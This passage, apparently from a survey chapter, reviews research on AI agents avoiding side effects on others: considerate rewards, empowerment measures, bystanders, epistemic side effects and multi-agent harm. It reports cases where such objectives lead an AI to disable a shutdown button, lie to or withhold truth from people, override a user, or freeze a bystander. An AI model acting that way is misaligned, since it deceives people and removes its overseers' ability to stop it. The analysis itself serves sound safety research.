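These results are weaker evidence than the table might suggest. Alamdari and colleagues designed the four scenarios to illustrate their approach and ran them in a deterministic simulation. Two of the scenarios depend on a difference in abilities that they built in, so the results don't show how often such differences matter in a real kitchen.

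Their own-ability method also differs slightly from the one Krakovna and colleagues proposed, because it leaves out the reference state. A cap at the initial state would remove the agent's incentives to preheat the oven and to bring the doll closer to its own door, but would not help in Peanut or Salt, because it adds no information about allergies or height. But the comparison also favoured the own-ability method by giving it the next agent's actual task instead of a uniform distribution over goal states.

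The considerate agent had the larger advantage because it knew the next agent's true value function. The experiment therefore shows how much correct information about others helps, but not whether a robot could obtain it. A considerate agent that wrongly believed the next cook had no allergies would clean once and stop, like the own-ability agent. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a bad distribution over value functions could even lead an agent to cause more harm while trying to help.

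### The case for using one's own abilities

Own-ability measures avoid this risk because the agent can learn what it can still do from its own experience, without modeling who else uses the kitchen or what they want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of such penalties, treats them as a rough substitute for the part of the reward that the designer left out, and lists less work for the designer as a main benefit. The forum post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* similarly argues that guaranteeing that an agent learns the right goal may be difficult, but keeping it able to pursue that goal may be more feasible.

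Researchers still build on this family of measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also relies on values that the agent estimates for itself in imagined situations. However, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the older measures protect only the agent's own options. Its method puts a constraint on harm to the recipient of care ahead of the agent's own objective.

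An own-ability measure probably still needs some information about people. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human preferences. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters if the water is special but perhaps not if it is ordinary, and only information about what people want can distinguish the two cases. She suggested building preferences into the measure, for instance by weighting the states that the agent should keep reachable.

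Such weights would help with the bucket but much less with the allergic cook. Suppose a designer gives a high weight to the state where the kitchen is disinfected. The robot can disinfect the kitchen in two steps at any time, so with γ = 0.99 the reachability of that state falls only from 1 to 0.98. The next cook, meanwhile, can't cook at all. The weight would have to be large enough for a 2 percent loss to outweigh the robot's extra work, and a designer would be unlikely to choose one that large without already knowing about the allergy.

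## What the acting agent must know about others, and how it should weigh them

A considerate agent disinfects the kitchen only if it knows that the next cook has allergies. In planning, this knowledge is a list of goals that other agents might have. In reinforcement learning, it is a probability distribution over their value functions. The distribution requires more information than the list, because a value function depends on what an agent can do and how it will behave as well as on what it wants.

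An agent with the wrong information can do harm while trying to help, as Alamdari and colleagues warn.

### When the guess is wrong

Suppose a robot has finished cooking and can switch on the oven before it leaves, which costs it one point. If the next cook wants to bake cookies, a hot oven saves them two points. But some cooks leave bread dough to rise in the cold oven, and heating it would ruin the dough, at a loss of 20 points. The robot can't see inside. If it believes that the probability of dough is p, and it uses the expected form of the considerate reward with α₁ = α₂ = 1 and no discounting, switching on the oven changes its reward by

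2(1 − p) − 20p − 1 = 1 − 22p.

The robot therefore switches on the oven if p is below about 4.5 percent. Suppose it believes that p is 1 percent, but the true figure is 20 percent. It switches on the oven, and the next cook loses 0.2 · 20 − 0.8 · 2 = 2.4 points on average. The robot also loses a point itself, whereas a robot that gave no weight to anyone else would have left the oven off.

Giving more weight to others can make the mistake more likely. If the robot believes that p is 5 percent, it expects the next cook to gain 0.9 points, so it leaves the oven off when α₂ = 1 and switches it on when α₂ = 2. The capped form would prevent this accident because it gives no credit for helping others. But it would not help a robot that must choose between two shelves for the salt and is wrong about the cook's height.

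### Inferring goals from behaviour

One remedy is for the agent to infer what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. In a simpler version, the agent keeps a list of candidate goals with a probability for each. After every action it observes, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would act this way, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

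For example, suppose a person in a corridor is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen or the laundry room. People turn left 80 percent of the time if they want the kitchen and 20 percent of the time if they want the laundry room. One left turn raises the probability of the kitchen to 80 percent, and a second raises it to 94 percent. But if the person is heading for the garage, which isn't on the agent's list of possible goals, the same two turns make the agent confident of a wrong answer. Further observations can't correct this, because a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

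*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested how much such errors matter. In its gridworld, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant that can't see the person's goal can move the blocks. When the assistant considered two candidate goals and one was correct, the person always reached the goal. When neither was correct, the success rate fell to 92 percent for a person who started in a corner and 55 percent for one who started in the centre. When the assistant treated every square as a candidate, the rates were 90 and 50 percent.

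The failures happened when the assistant moved a block onto the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress. An agent trying to be considerate to whoever comes next faces an additional difficulty, because it may have to act before seeing that person do anything.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

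An agent that has no information about others can assume that they are like itself. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that estimates another agent's prospects by imagining that the two have swapped places. It learns two functions. The ordinary function Q estimates the agent's own long-run reward for each action in each state. The empathic function, which the agent uses to choose its actions, learns from the target

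β · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s″, a),

where r is the agent's reward for the step, s′ is the next state, s″ is the same state with the two agents swapped, and each maximum is over the actions a. The weight β measures selfishness. At β = 1 the agent considers only itself, and at β = 0 only the other agent, whose rewards it estimates by its own standards.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns one point for every step it survives, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. The cat is the only danger in the room and disappears if harmed, so a selfish robot has a reason to harm it. The robot learns from its own experience that being hit ends its rewards. When it evaluates a situation from the cat's position, it therefore assigns a low value if the cat is about to be hit. Less selfish robots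 learned more slowly but harmed the cat less often, and they eventually learned to survive without harming it. A penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced the harm, but designers can add such a penalty only if they think of the cat in advance.

In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human can collect batteries from a shared set of nine. Each agent's first battery is worth 1 point to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. Suppose there were only five batteries, and the robot had collected four and the human none. The last battery would be worth 0.6 to the robot and 1 to the human, so if the human would otherwise get it, the robot should take it only if 0.6β > 1 − β, or β > 0.625. In the experiment, the rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

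The method works in these tests because the robot and the other agent have similar rewards. Collisions hurt both the robot and the cat, and the human values batteries on the same scale as the robot does. But Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket would be wrong to assume that a cat wants the same. They suggest separating rewards that most bodies share, such as avoiding physical damage, from rewards specific to one task, and letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly wrong for it.

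Swapping places is also harder than it sounds. The researchers hand-coded it for only one other agent, and their code gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

### Protecting influence without guessing goals

The assistant of Du and colleagues tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next, so it doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Formally, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that follows, over all ways of choosing the actions. In a deterministic environment, this is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in a given number of steps. With base 2, someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and loses one bit if a block cuts this to four. Someone whose actions make no difference has an empowerment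 of zero.

The assistant's reward is its ordinary reward plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. In the gridworld with the blocks, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials from either starting position, but from the centre this took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the assistant had to choose between two candidate goals that included the right one. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. An assistant that had put a block on the person's goal could switch to increasing empowerment and would then move the block away.

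They also ran a study in which 20 people played a video game, trying to land a spacecraft with the help of a copilot program. Adding a rough substitute for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 percent. The copilot slowed the craft and kept it stable, which made it easier to steer. But when the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing is the player's goal, but it uses up the many options a player has in the air.

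Alamdari and colleagues make the related objection that irrelevant features of the environment may influence empowerment. A panel of ten light switches adds ten bits to a person's empowerment if they have time to set them all, even if no one cares about the lights.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to assistants that suggest computer code. A programmer writing routine code has little empowerment in the paper's sense, because the next lines are easy to predict. The method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the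 time. They also accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and later deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study considered only one programmer working with one assistant, and did not measure effects on other people who depend on the same code.

Heitzig and Potham base their measure of human power on goals instead. Let C(g) be the probability that a person would reach goal g if they had it, with a discount for delay. In the 2026 version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the person's power is

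I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

summed over all the goals a person might have. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but 2 is their preferred choice.) Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 · 1/4) = 0 bits. A robot that increases this measure therefore has a reason to make its help reliable.

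Such a robot needs no beliefs about people's actual goals, but it does need a model of how they would behave if they had each possible goal. This model can include their mistakes. In one toy model, people give or confirm the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and a robot that accounts for this asks for confirmation once before obeying.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also describes some less welcome behaviour. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. The button result is a theorem about a toy model, the point about false beliefs is an informal conjecture, and neither has experimental support yet.

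### Bystanders

Most work on empowerment involves one assistant and one user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander who shared the environment but whom the assistant was not told to help. They generated 400 small random gridworlds, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of gridworlds in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

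| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants that inferred goals learned to freeze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistants had less reason to freeze it, because they calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

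The figures depend on which reference assistant is used for comparison. In one layout the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it would never help the user. The bystander counts as disempowered because the reference is an assistant that acts at random, which will sometimes move the box by accident. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with an assistant that does nothing, so the table partly measures a failure to help.

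The assistant disempowered the bystander less when it maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The experiment gave both people equal weight, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

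### Points on different scales

Even an agent that inferred everyone's rewards perfectly would have trouble comparing them. Multiplying all of one cook's rewards by ten doesn't change the cook's best actions, so someone watching a perfectly rational cook couldn't detect the change. But that cook would then count ten times as much in a sum over all the cooks. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and suggest that the caring coefficients could put rewards on a common scale, though they add that the right values may be hard to determine.

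Looking only at the worst-off agent doesn't avoid the problem, because identifying that agent requires values with a common zero as well as the common unit needed for a sum. For example, adding 100 points to one agent's value in every final state doesn't change which state has the highest sum, but it may mean that this agent is never the worst-off.

A designer could rescale each person's values so that their worst possible outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. This prevents anyone from gaining influence just because their values are larger numbers. But it also gives missing a bus the same weight as losing a finger, if each is the worst outcome that someone faces.

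Heitzig and Potham avoid reward scales by measuring only the chance of reaching each goal, which always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having unusually intense preferences. But this treats all goals alike, so a choice between 16 wallpapers is worth 4 bits, while a choice between staying in hospital and going home is worth 1. They suggest that a robot could weight goals by how likely a person is to have them and update these weights as it learns. This would help in the wallpaper case, but it would also bring back some of the errors that come from inferring people's goals.

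To combine the power of several people, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

summed over the people, where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and P is 0. If one of them loses the last bit, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P stays below 0 however much power the other gains. With ξ = 3, gains to as many as seven other people who started with 1 bit each can't make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme, and defend it as a way of guaranteeing everyone a minimum of individual rights.

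### Who sets the weights, and whether help should count

The designer sets the caring coefficients in the considerate reward. The designer of a personal assistant may have little reason to give bystanders any weight, since doing so would reduce the customers' reward. Even if each group voted on its own value function, someone would still have to define the groups and set the weights between them.

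Heitzig and Potham limit the designer's discretion by requiring that the total stay the same when two people swap their levels of power. This prevents the designer from favouring named individuals, but also from giving special protection to someone like the garden owner in the earlier experiment. The designer still chooses ξ and decides who counts as a person.

The designer must also choose whether the agent should earn reward for helping others or only avoid harming them. Bussmann and colleagues compare this choice to two moral rules. Their method follows the golden rule, which is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. The silver rule is only to avoid doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. They suggest approximating it by counting only the other agent's negative rewards. But whether a reward is negative depends on where the designer sets zero. In a gridworld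 where agents earn −1 for every step and nothing else, all rewards are negative, so this version would still reward the agent for saving others a step. The capped form avoids this problem by comparing the outcome with the starting state.

An agent that only avoids harm is less likely to ruin someone's dough while trying to help, but it would also leave the bystander behind the box. The case for rewarding help is therefore stronger when the agent has good information about the people it affects. One compromise is to weight gains less than losses. In the oven example, a robot that counted gains at half their value would expect a benefit of at most one point, which would never outweigh the point it has to give up.

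### The argument from pluralistic alignment

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* applies the considerate reward to pluralistic alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve people with different values. It proposes that agentic AI systems, which pursue complex goals with little direct supervision, should pursue their own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group, and should protect other people's agency where this serves that welfare. Such systems don't have to conform to anyone's preferences or to social norms, although doing so will often be useful.

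The considerate reward suits this aim because it can represent conflicting values without first merging them. In the paper's example, a robot chef in a student kitchen should leave some milk if others are likely to need it and avoid contaminating food for students with severe allergies. Each student can have a separate value function, and the robot doesn't need to decide which student is right about the kitchen's purpose.

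Some disagreements are harder to express this way. A student who keeps kosher may be unable to use a pan after the robot has cooked pork in it, and a value function can represent this as a lost ability. Another student may object to the robot cooking pork at all, even in a separate pan. The cooking doesn't make anything this student wants to do later harder, so the designer would have to choose a number for the objection itself. The proposal also relies on a measure of group welfare, but people with different values may disagree about whether that measure should be a sum or give priority to the worst-off.

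The paper has no new experiments, and its evidence comes from the 2022 work, including the gridworld with the garden. That evidence shows that a designer can change an agent's behaviour by changing the weights, but not that an agent can learn the values of a diverse group or that the group would accept the result. The fence loses more points than it saves, so it conflicts with the paper's definition if welfare is the unweighted sum of everyone's points. The paper describes the work as possible first steps.

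### Turning the method against others

Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could misuse this approach by training an agent to make others worse off. This requires only a change of sign in the caring coefficients. Suppose an agent can lock a shared toolbox when it leaves. If it does, it loses one point and the next agent loses 20. An agent with α₂ = 0 wouldn't lock the toolbox. With α₂ = −0.1, the next agent's loss adds two points to the acting agent's reward, so it locks the toolbox. Any weight below −0.05 has the same effect.

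Better knowledge of others makes a hostile agent more dangerous. A hostile robot that knew about the next cook's allergy could contaminate exactly the surfaces the cook needs. Methods for inferring people's rewards or measuring their empowerment carry the same risk as the considerate reward itself, because an agent can use the results to reduce what people can do.

Allowing only positive weights would not remove the risk. Someone could multiply the next agent's value function by −1 and give it a positive weight, which produces the same behaviour as a negative weight. The restriction would also prevent some harmless uses of negative weights, such as keeping deer out of a vegetable garden. Anyone checking whether an agent is considerate would therefore have to examine the value functions as well as the weights.

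## Side effects on what others know and believe

In the earlier experiments on the considerate reward, when a robot moves the salt, the cook goes straight to the new shelf, because the value functions assume that everyone can see the whole environment. A real cook would probably look in the old place first. A robot can therefore make someone's next task harder by moving things, even if it leaves everything they need within easy reach.

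*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea of side effects to knowledge and beliefs. An epistemic side effect is a change in an agent's knowledge or beliefs that the acting agent causes but that its objective did not specify. Standard reward functions allow such effects because they depend only on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs.

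McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones. People can see physical damage and respond to it, but they can't inspect someone else's beliefs. One of her examples is a driver who hears "turn right", wrongly infers that the speaker has checked for cyclists, and hits one.

### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

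An agent can give others a false belief by telling them something untrue, by doing something that they misinterpret, or by changing the world without their noticing. If a housemate secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, the person who was saving it for after dinner still thinks it is there. In a state of ignorance, a person has no answer instead of a wrong one. For example, someone whose password has changed may not know how to get into their account. (Until they find out about the change, they have a false belief, namely that the old password works.)

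A true belief can also do harm when it is combined with a false one. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. There is a pandemic, so if his virtual assistant corrects only the first belief, he may go to the mall and get infected. A true belief can also reveal something private, such as plans for a surprise party.

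The cake example shows how people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true. Before the housemate eats the cake, the other person knows that it is in the fridge. Afterwards, they still believe it is there, but this no longer counts as knowledge because the cake is gone.

An agent therefore can't avoid epistemic side effects just by leaving people's beliefs as they are. Klassen and colleagues make this point about a reward, described by Wang and others in 2020, that encourages a robot to keep a person's belief stable. That reward would give the robot a reason not to mention the missing cake.

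### Values that depend on what someone has seen

Suppose a person needs four steps to fetch a plate from either of two cupboards and loses one point per step. A robot has moved the plates from the right cupboard to the corner cupboard. If the person saw this, they go straight to the corner, and the value of the situation to them is −4. If they didn't, they search the right cupboard first and need 11 steps in all, so the value is −11. The plates are in the same place in both cases, so a value function V(s) that depends only on the state can't give the correct value in both.

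*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that, for agents that see only part of their environment, averaging the two values would not solve the problem in general. The average requires the probability of each history (a sequence of past actions and observations) given the current state. This probability is generally undefined, because histories can have any length and the state alone does not reveal how much time has passed. Even when V(s) is well defined, it can be too high or too low for an agent with a particular history. The paper is about training a single agent. A considerate robot has a further reason not to use an average, because it has to distinguish between moving the plates in front of the person and moving them in secret.

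Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function that Baisero and Amato define over both histories and states. V(h, s) is the return that the person can expect if they have observed h and the true state is s. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens when they do it. The robot's reward for a run that starts in s₀ and has now reached sₜ₊₁ is

- α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), if sₜ₊₁ is not terminal;
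- α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(h, sₜ₊₁), if sₜ₊₁ is terminal.

As in the original considerate reward, r is the robot's own reward, γ the discount factor, α₁ and α₂ the caring coefficients, and P(V) the probability of each value function the person might have. The new variable, h, contains everything the person observed while the robot was acting. The reward therefore depends on the whole run, unless the person saw none of it, in which case h is empty and the last step is enough to calculate the reward.

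In the plate example, suppose leaving the plates in the corner cupboard saves the robot five steps, with α₁ = α₂ = 1 and no discounting. If the person is watching, the robot should leave them there, because the person loses nothing. If the person isn't watching, the robot should put them back, because the person would otherwise lose seven points.

The robot still needs the probabilities P(V). In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, the 2022 workshop version of the paper, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggest that the robot could simulate the person by sampling reward functions the person might have, learning a policy for each, and estimating the corresponding value functions. This requires the robot to know what the person can observe and to have actions equivalent to the person's, so it would not suit a wheeled robot that shares a kitchen with someone who can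 climb on a chair.

The 2023 paper also has a capped version, which gives no credit for making the person better off than at the start. Unlike the original capped form, it averages over the guesses about the person before comparing how well off they are at the end and at the start, so a gain under one guess can offset a loss under another.

### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the approach in a small simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, then a person comes in. The robot can see everything, but the person can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. Each action carries a one-point penalty. The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and trained the robot by Q-learning, with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 4.01 and no discounting.

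The experiment compared the considerate robot with two others. One was an unmodified robot, which had only its original reward. The other had a considerate reward but assumed that the person could see everything. The table shows how many points the person lost because of each robot's actions.

| Experiment | The person's situation | Considerate robot | Unmodified robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything |
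|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | needs dishes, will search both cupboards | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | needs utensils, will search both cupboards | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | needs dishes, will search only one cupboard | 0 | never finishes | 0 |
| D | can't see that the floor is wet | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E | doesn't know about some expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both for its meal and can leave them in either cupboard. The unmodified robot leaves everything in the corner because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the person sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, which is easier to reach for someone who knows where things are. The considerate robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting dishes and wanting utensils. It returns everything to its original place, which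 loses it four points.

In C, the person would give up searching after one cupboard, and the robot did not know that this was possible. The robot still did no harm, because someone who finds things where they expect them never has to search.

The robot that assumes the person sees everything loses only one point in these three experiments, partly by luck. In A and C the person needs dishes, which belong in the cupboard where this robot puts everything. If the person in C had needed utensils, they would have looked in the corner cupboard, found nothing and given up.

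The robots' behavior differs more clearly in the last two experiments. In experiment D, a sign warns that the floor is wet. If the robot drives over the sign and knocks it down, the person slips and loses ten points. The considerate robot goes around the sign, at a penalty of two points. The robot that assumes the person sees everything knocks the sign over, because someone who could see the wet floor would not need a sign.

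In E the person needs only the fridge, but the right cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the cupboard door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired. They lose three points for the time it takes to eat it and another five for getting sick. The considerate robot takes an extra step to close the door. The other two robots leave it open, presumably because the unmodified one ignores the person and the other assumes the person already knows that the food is there and has expired.

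The results in D and E hardly depend on the weight. If the robot is sure how the person will react, it goes around the sign for any α₂ above 0.2 and closes the cupboard for any α₂ above 1/8. The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed the scenarios to illustrate their approach and gave the robot largely correct information about the person. In all five experiments, h is empty because the person never sees the robot act. The experiments therefore test whether a robot can allow for outdated beliefs and for the clues it leaves behind, but not whether it can keep track of what someone has watched it do.

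### Deception that costs nothing

The reward discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected return. Suppose a robot falsely tells someone that it has cleaned the oven. If the person never uses the oven, the lie doesn't affect their return, so the reward doesn't discourage it. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't penalise false beliefs directly, although people may regard such beliefs as bad in themselves.

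The reward can favour a lie over an honest warning. Suppose Bob knows that the mall is open and is about to go there, which would lower his return by 20 points. His assistant can keep him at home by falsely saying that the mall is closed, which takes one step, or by explaining that there is an outbreak, which takes two. Bob's return is the same either way, so the assistant lies. Raising the weight on Bob's return would not help, because the options differ only in the number of steps the assistant takes. The capped version would remove the assistant's reason to either lie to Bob or warn him.

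A lie may also do harm that the value function leaves out. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) studied a robot that helps one person compete against another. They found that a robot rewarded only for the team's performance may resort to reverse psychology, and they warn that its human teammate's trust will collapse if the teammate discovers this. They propose a reward that depends on the robot's estimate of the teammate's beliefs about trust, including false ones. This gives the robot a reason to avoid some deception, though perhaps not deception that the teammate is unlikely to discover.

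### Hiding the truth for someone's benefit

In the expired-food experiment, the considerate robot protects the person by keeping true information from them. Closing a cupboard is a mild way to do this, but the formula does not distinguish it from other forms of concealment. A robot that could also tell the person that the food had expired would still close the door if that took fewer steps. The expired food would then still be there for the next person who opened the cupboard.

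A small risk is enough to make the robot hide something. Preventing a loss of eight points is worth 8 · 4.01, or about 32 points, to the robot, and closing the door loses it one point. If people who don't eat the food ignore it, the robot will close the door whenever the person has more than about a 3 percent chance of eating it.

In the workshop version, Klassen and colleagues warn that AI systems that try to guide people's mental states could become oppressive. Their example is a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting the reader. The considerate reward would encourage this if the reader's value function included the distress but not the wish to be informed. That wish is hard to include because tasks whose goal is to find something out are difficult to model without an explicit representation of beliefs.

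But concealment is not always wrong, as in the case of the surprise party. Klassen and colleagues also mention that many people find it acceptable for parents to tell their children about the tooth fairy, even though this creates a false belief. They leave open which principles should decide such cases, and add that real environments contain many people whose aims may conflict.

### Planning with explicit beliefs

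The remedy that Klassen and colleagues propose is to represent beliefs explicitly, so that a designer can attach a penalty to a false belief itself. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, take a step in this direction, although in symbolic planning and not in reinforcement learning. Their planner has a compulsory goal and a weighted list of optional preferences about what other agents believe. For a fact ℓ and another agent i, two of the types are:

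- truth, where the planning agent believes ℓ and believes that agent i does too;
- misconception, where the planning agent believes that ℓ is false and that agent i believes it is true.

The weights can be any real number. With a negative weight on misconceptions, the lie about the oven would lower a plan's score even if nobody ever used the oven. So would secretly eating the cake, because it makes the housemate's belief false. Preferences can also be about particular people. For example, a robot could prefer that Bob, but not Alice, knows where it has put something.

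To find plans, the researchers first turn statements about beliefs into ordinary fluents. They then use Keyder and Geffner's method to turn the preferences into action costs, as in the side effect compilations. They tested this on nine small problems in which agents move around and make announcements that may be false. In one problem with four other agents, a plan that only had to reach the goal took four actions. With preferences for spreading true beliefs added, the planner found an 11-action plan that satisfied 15 of a possible 16 preferences. With eight other agents and a longer goal, it satisfied 37 of a possible 64 within the time limit, and the researchers know that a better plan exists.

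These experiments did not test whether the planner avoids harm, because every preference had a weight of +1, including those for misconceptions. The planner was therefore trying to spread false beliefs, and in the problem with four other agents it created 11 of a possible 16.

A penalty for misconceptions would also leave a loophole, because an agent can remove a false belief by making it true. Baking another cake would be a welcome way to do this. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which an AI agent could make trades that cause a false market prediction to come true. Anyone who had believed the prediction would then hold a true belief, and the penalty would disappear.

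Robotics researchers also use explicit models of beliefs, but mostly to help people and robots work together. In *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024), a person and a robot sort cubes into boxes. While the person is away fetching a cube, the robot keeps track of everything the person might think it has done. When they meet again, it can tell the person which box is empty or place the next cube where the person can see it. The robot corrects only the false beliefs that matter to the task, so again there would be no penalty for a harmless deception.

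Keeping track of these possibilities is slow. Planning took about three and a half hours with three cubes, two opaque boxes and up to four robot actions during the person's absence, compared with 14 seconds with two cubes and up to two actions.

Even a fast planner would need a realistic model of how people form beliefs. Classical epistemic logic, which *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* builds on, assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Klassen and colleagues point out that real people miss conclusions, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things. They suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model could instead predict what people would believe in a given situation. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) covers a narrower case, in which a person teaches an AI agent by demonstration. The agent models what the teacher believes about it, including possible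 mistakes and their causes, and adapts its feedback accordingly.

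## Joint side effects: harm that no agent causes alone

A robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor leaves just enough room for a worker to get past. If several robots carry large shelves through it at the same time, the worker can't get through. This is a joint side effect, because no robot would have blocked the way alone. The example comes from *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024). Each robot's model covers everything it needs to move its own shelf, but no model covers the shelves' combined effect on the corridor. Robots that do their own jobs perfectly can therefore still block the corridor, and testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

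### Why one robot's point of view is not enough

When agents act simultaneously, the considerate reward treats the others as part of the acting agent's environment. A single considerate robot that knows when the others will be in the corridor can still foresee the blockage and go another way. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's argument that such methods ignore the interactions that produce joint side effects is therefore a little too strong for a single considerate robot.

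This reasoning causes problems when every robot uses it. Suppose a worker can get past one large shelf but not two, and three robots, each carrying a shelf, are about to enter the corridor. Each robot treats the other two robots' plans as fixed. If it alone detours, two shelves remain in the corridor and the worker still can't pass. All three robots therefore go in, however much weight they give to the worker. With only two robots, each would calculate that its own detour clears the way, and if they replanned at the same moment, both would detour although one detour would have been enough.

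In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier methods make only one agent responsible for considering the others. They want all the agents to share this responsibility, so the agents have to decide who gives way.

### Separate tasks and a shared penalty

Both papers use a decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. The joint state s lists the states of all m agents (s₁, …, sₘ), and the joint action a lists their actions. For the agents' tasks, the model makes two simplifying assumptions:

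- each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so T(s′ | s, a) is the product of the separate probabilities Tᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ);
- the team's reward for its tasks is the sum of separate rewards Rᵢ, each of which depends only on agent i.

Under these assumptions, the team's problem splits into m single-agent problems, which greatly reduces the computation needed. A robot that pushes a box around a floor of 49 squares has at most 98 states, since on each square it either has the box or doesn't. Planning separately for seven such robots involves 686 states in total, compared with about 87 trillion joint states if they plan together.

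The side effects make the agents dependent on each other again. They enter the model as a joint penalty R_N(s, a), a single number for the harm done by all agents together. In the corridor, this penalty might be 0 for one shelf and 10 for two. Separate penalties that each depend only on one robot's actions cannot add up to the same result. Either robot must be able to enter alone without a penalty, so the sum would also be 0 when both enter.

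Because the model assumes that robots never obstruct each other, the joint penalty can only represent harm to someone or something outside the team, such as the worker. This is odd, since shelves that leave no room for a person would probably get in the way of other robots too. Unlike the goal side effect score and the considerate reward, the model also doesn't calculate what the worker can still do. It needs no list of the worker's goals, but someone has to supply a number for the harm.

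### The task first, side effects second

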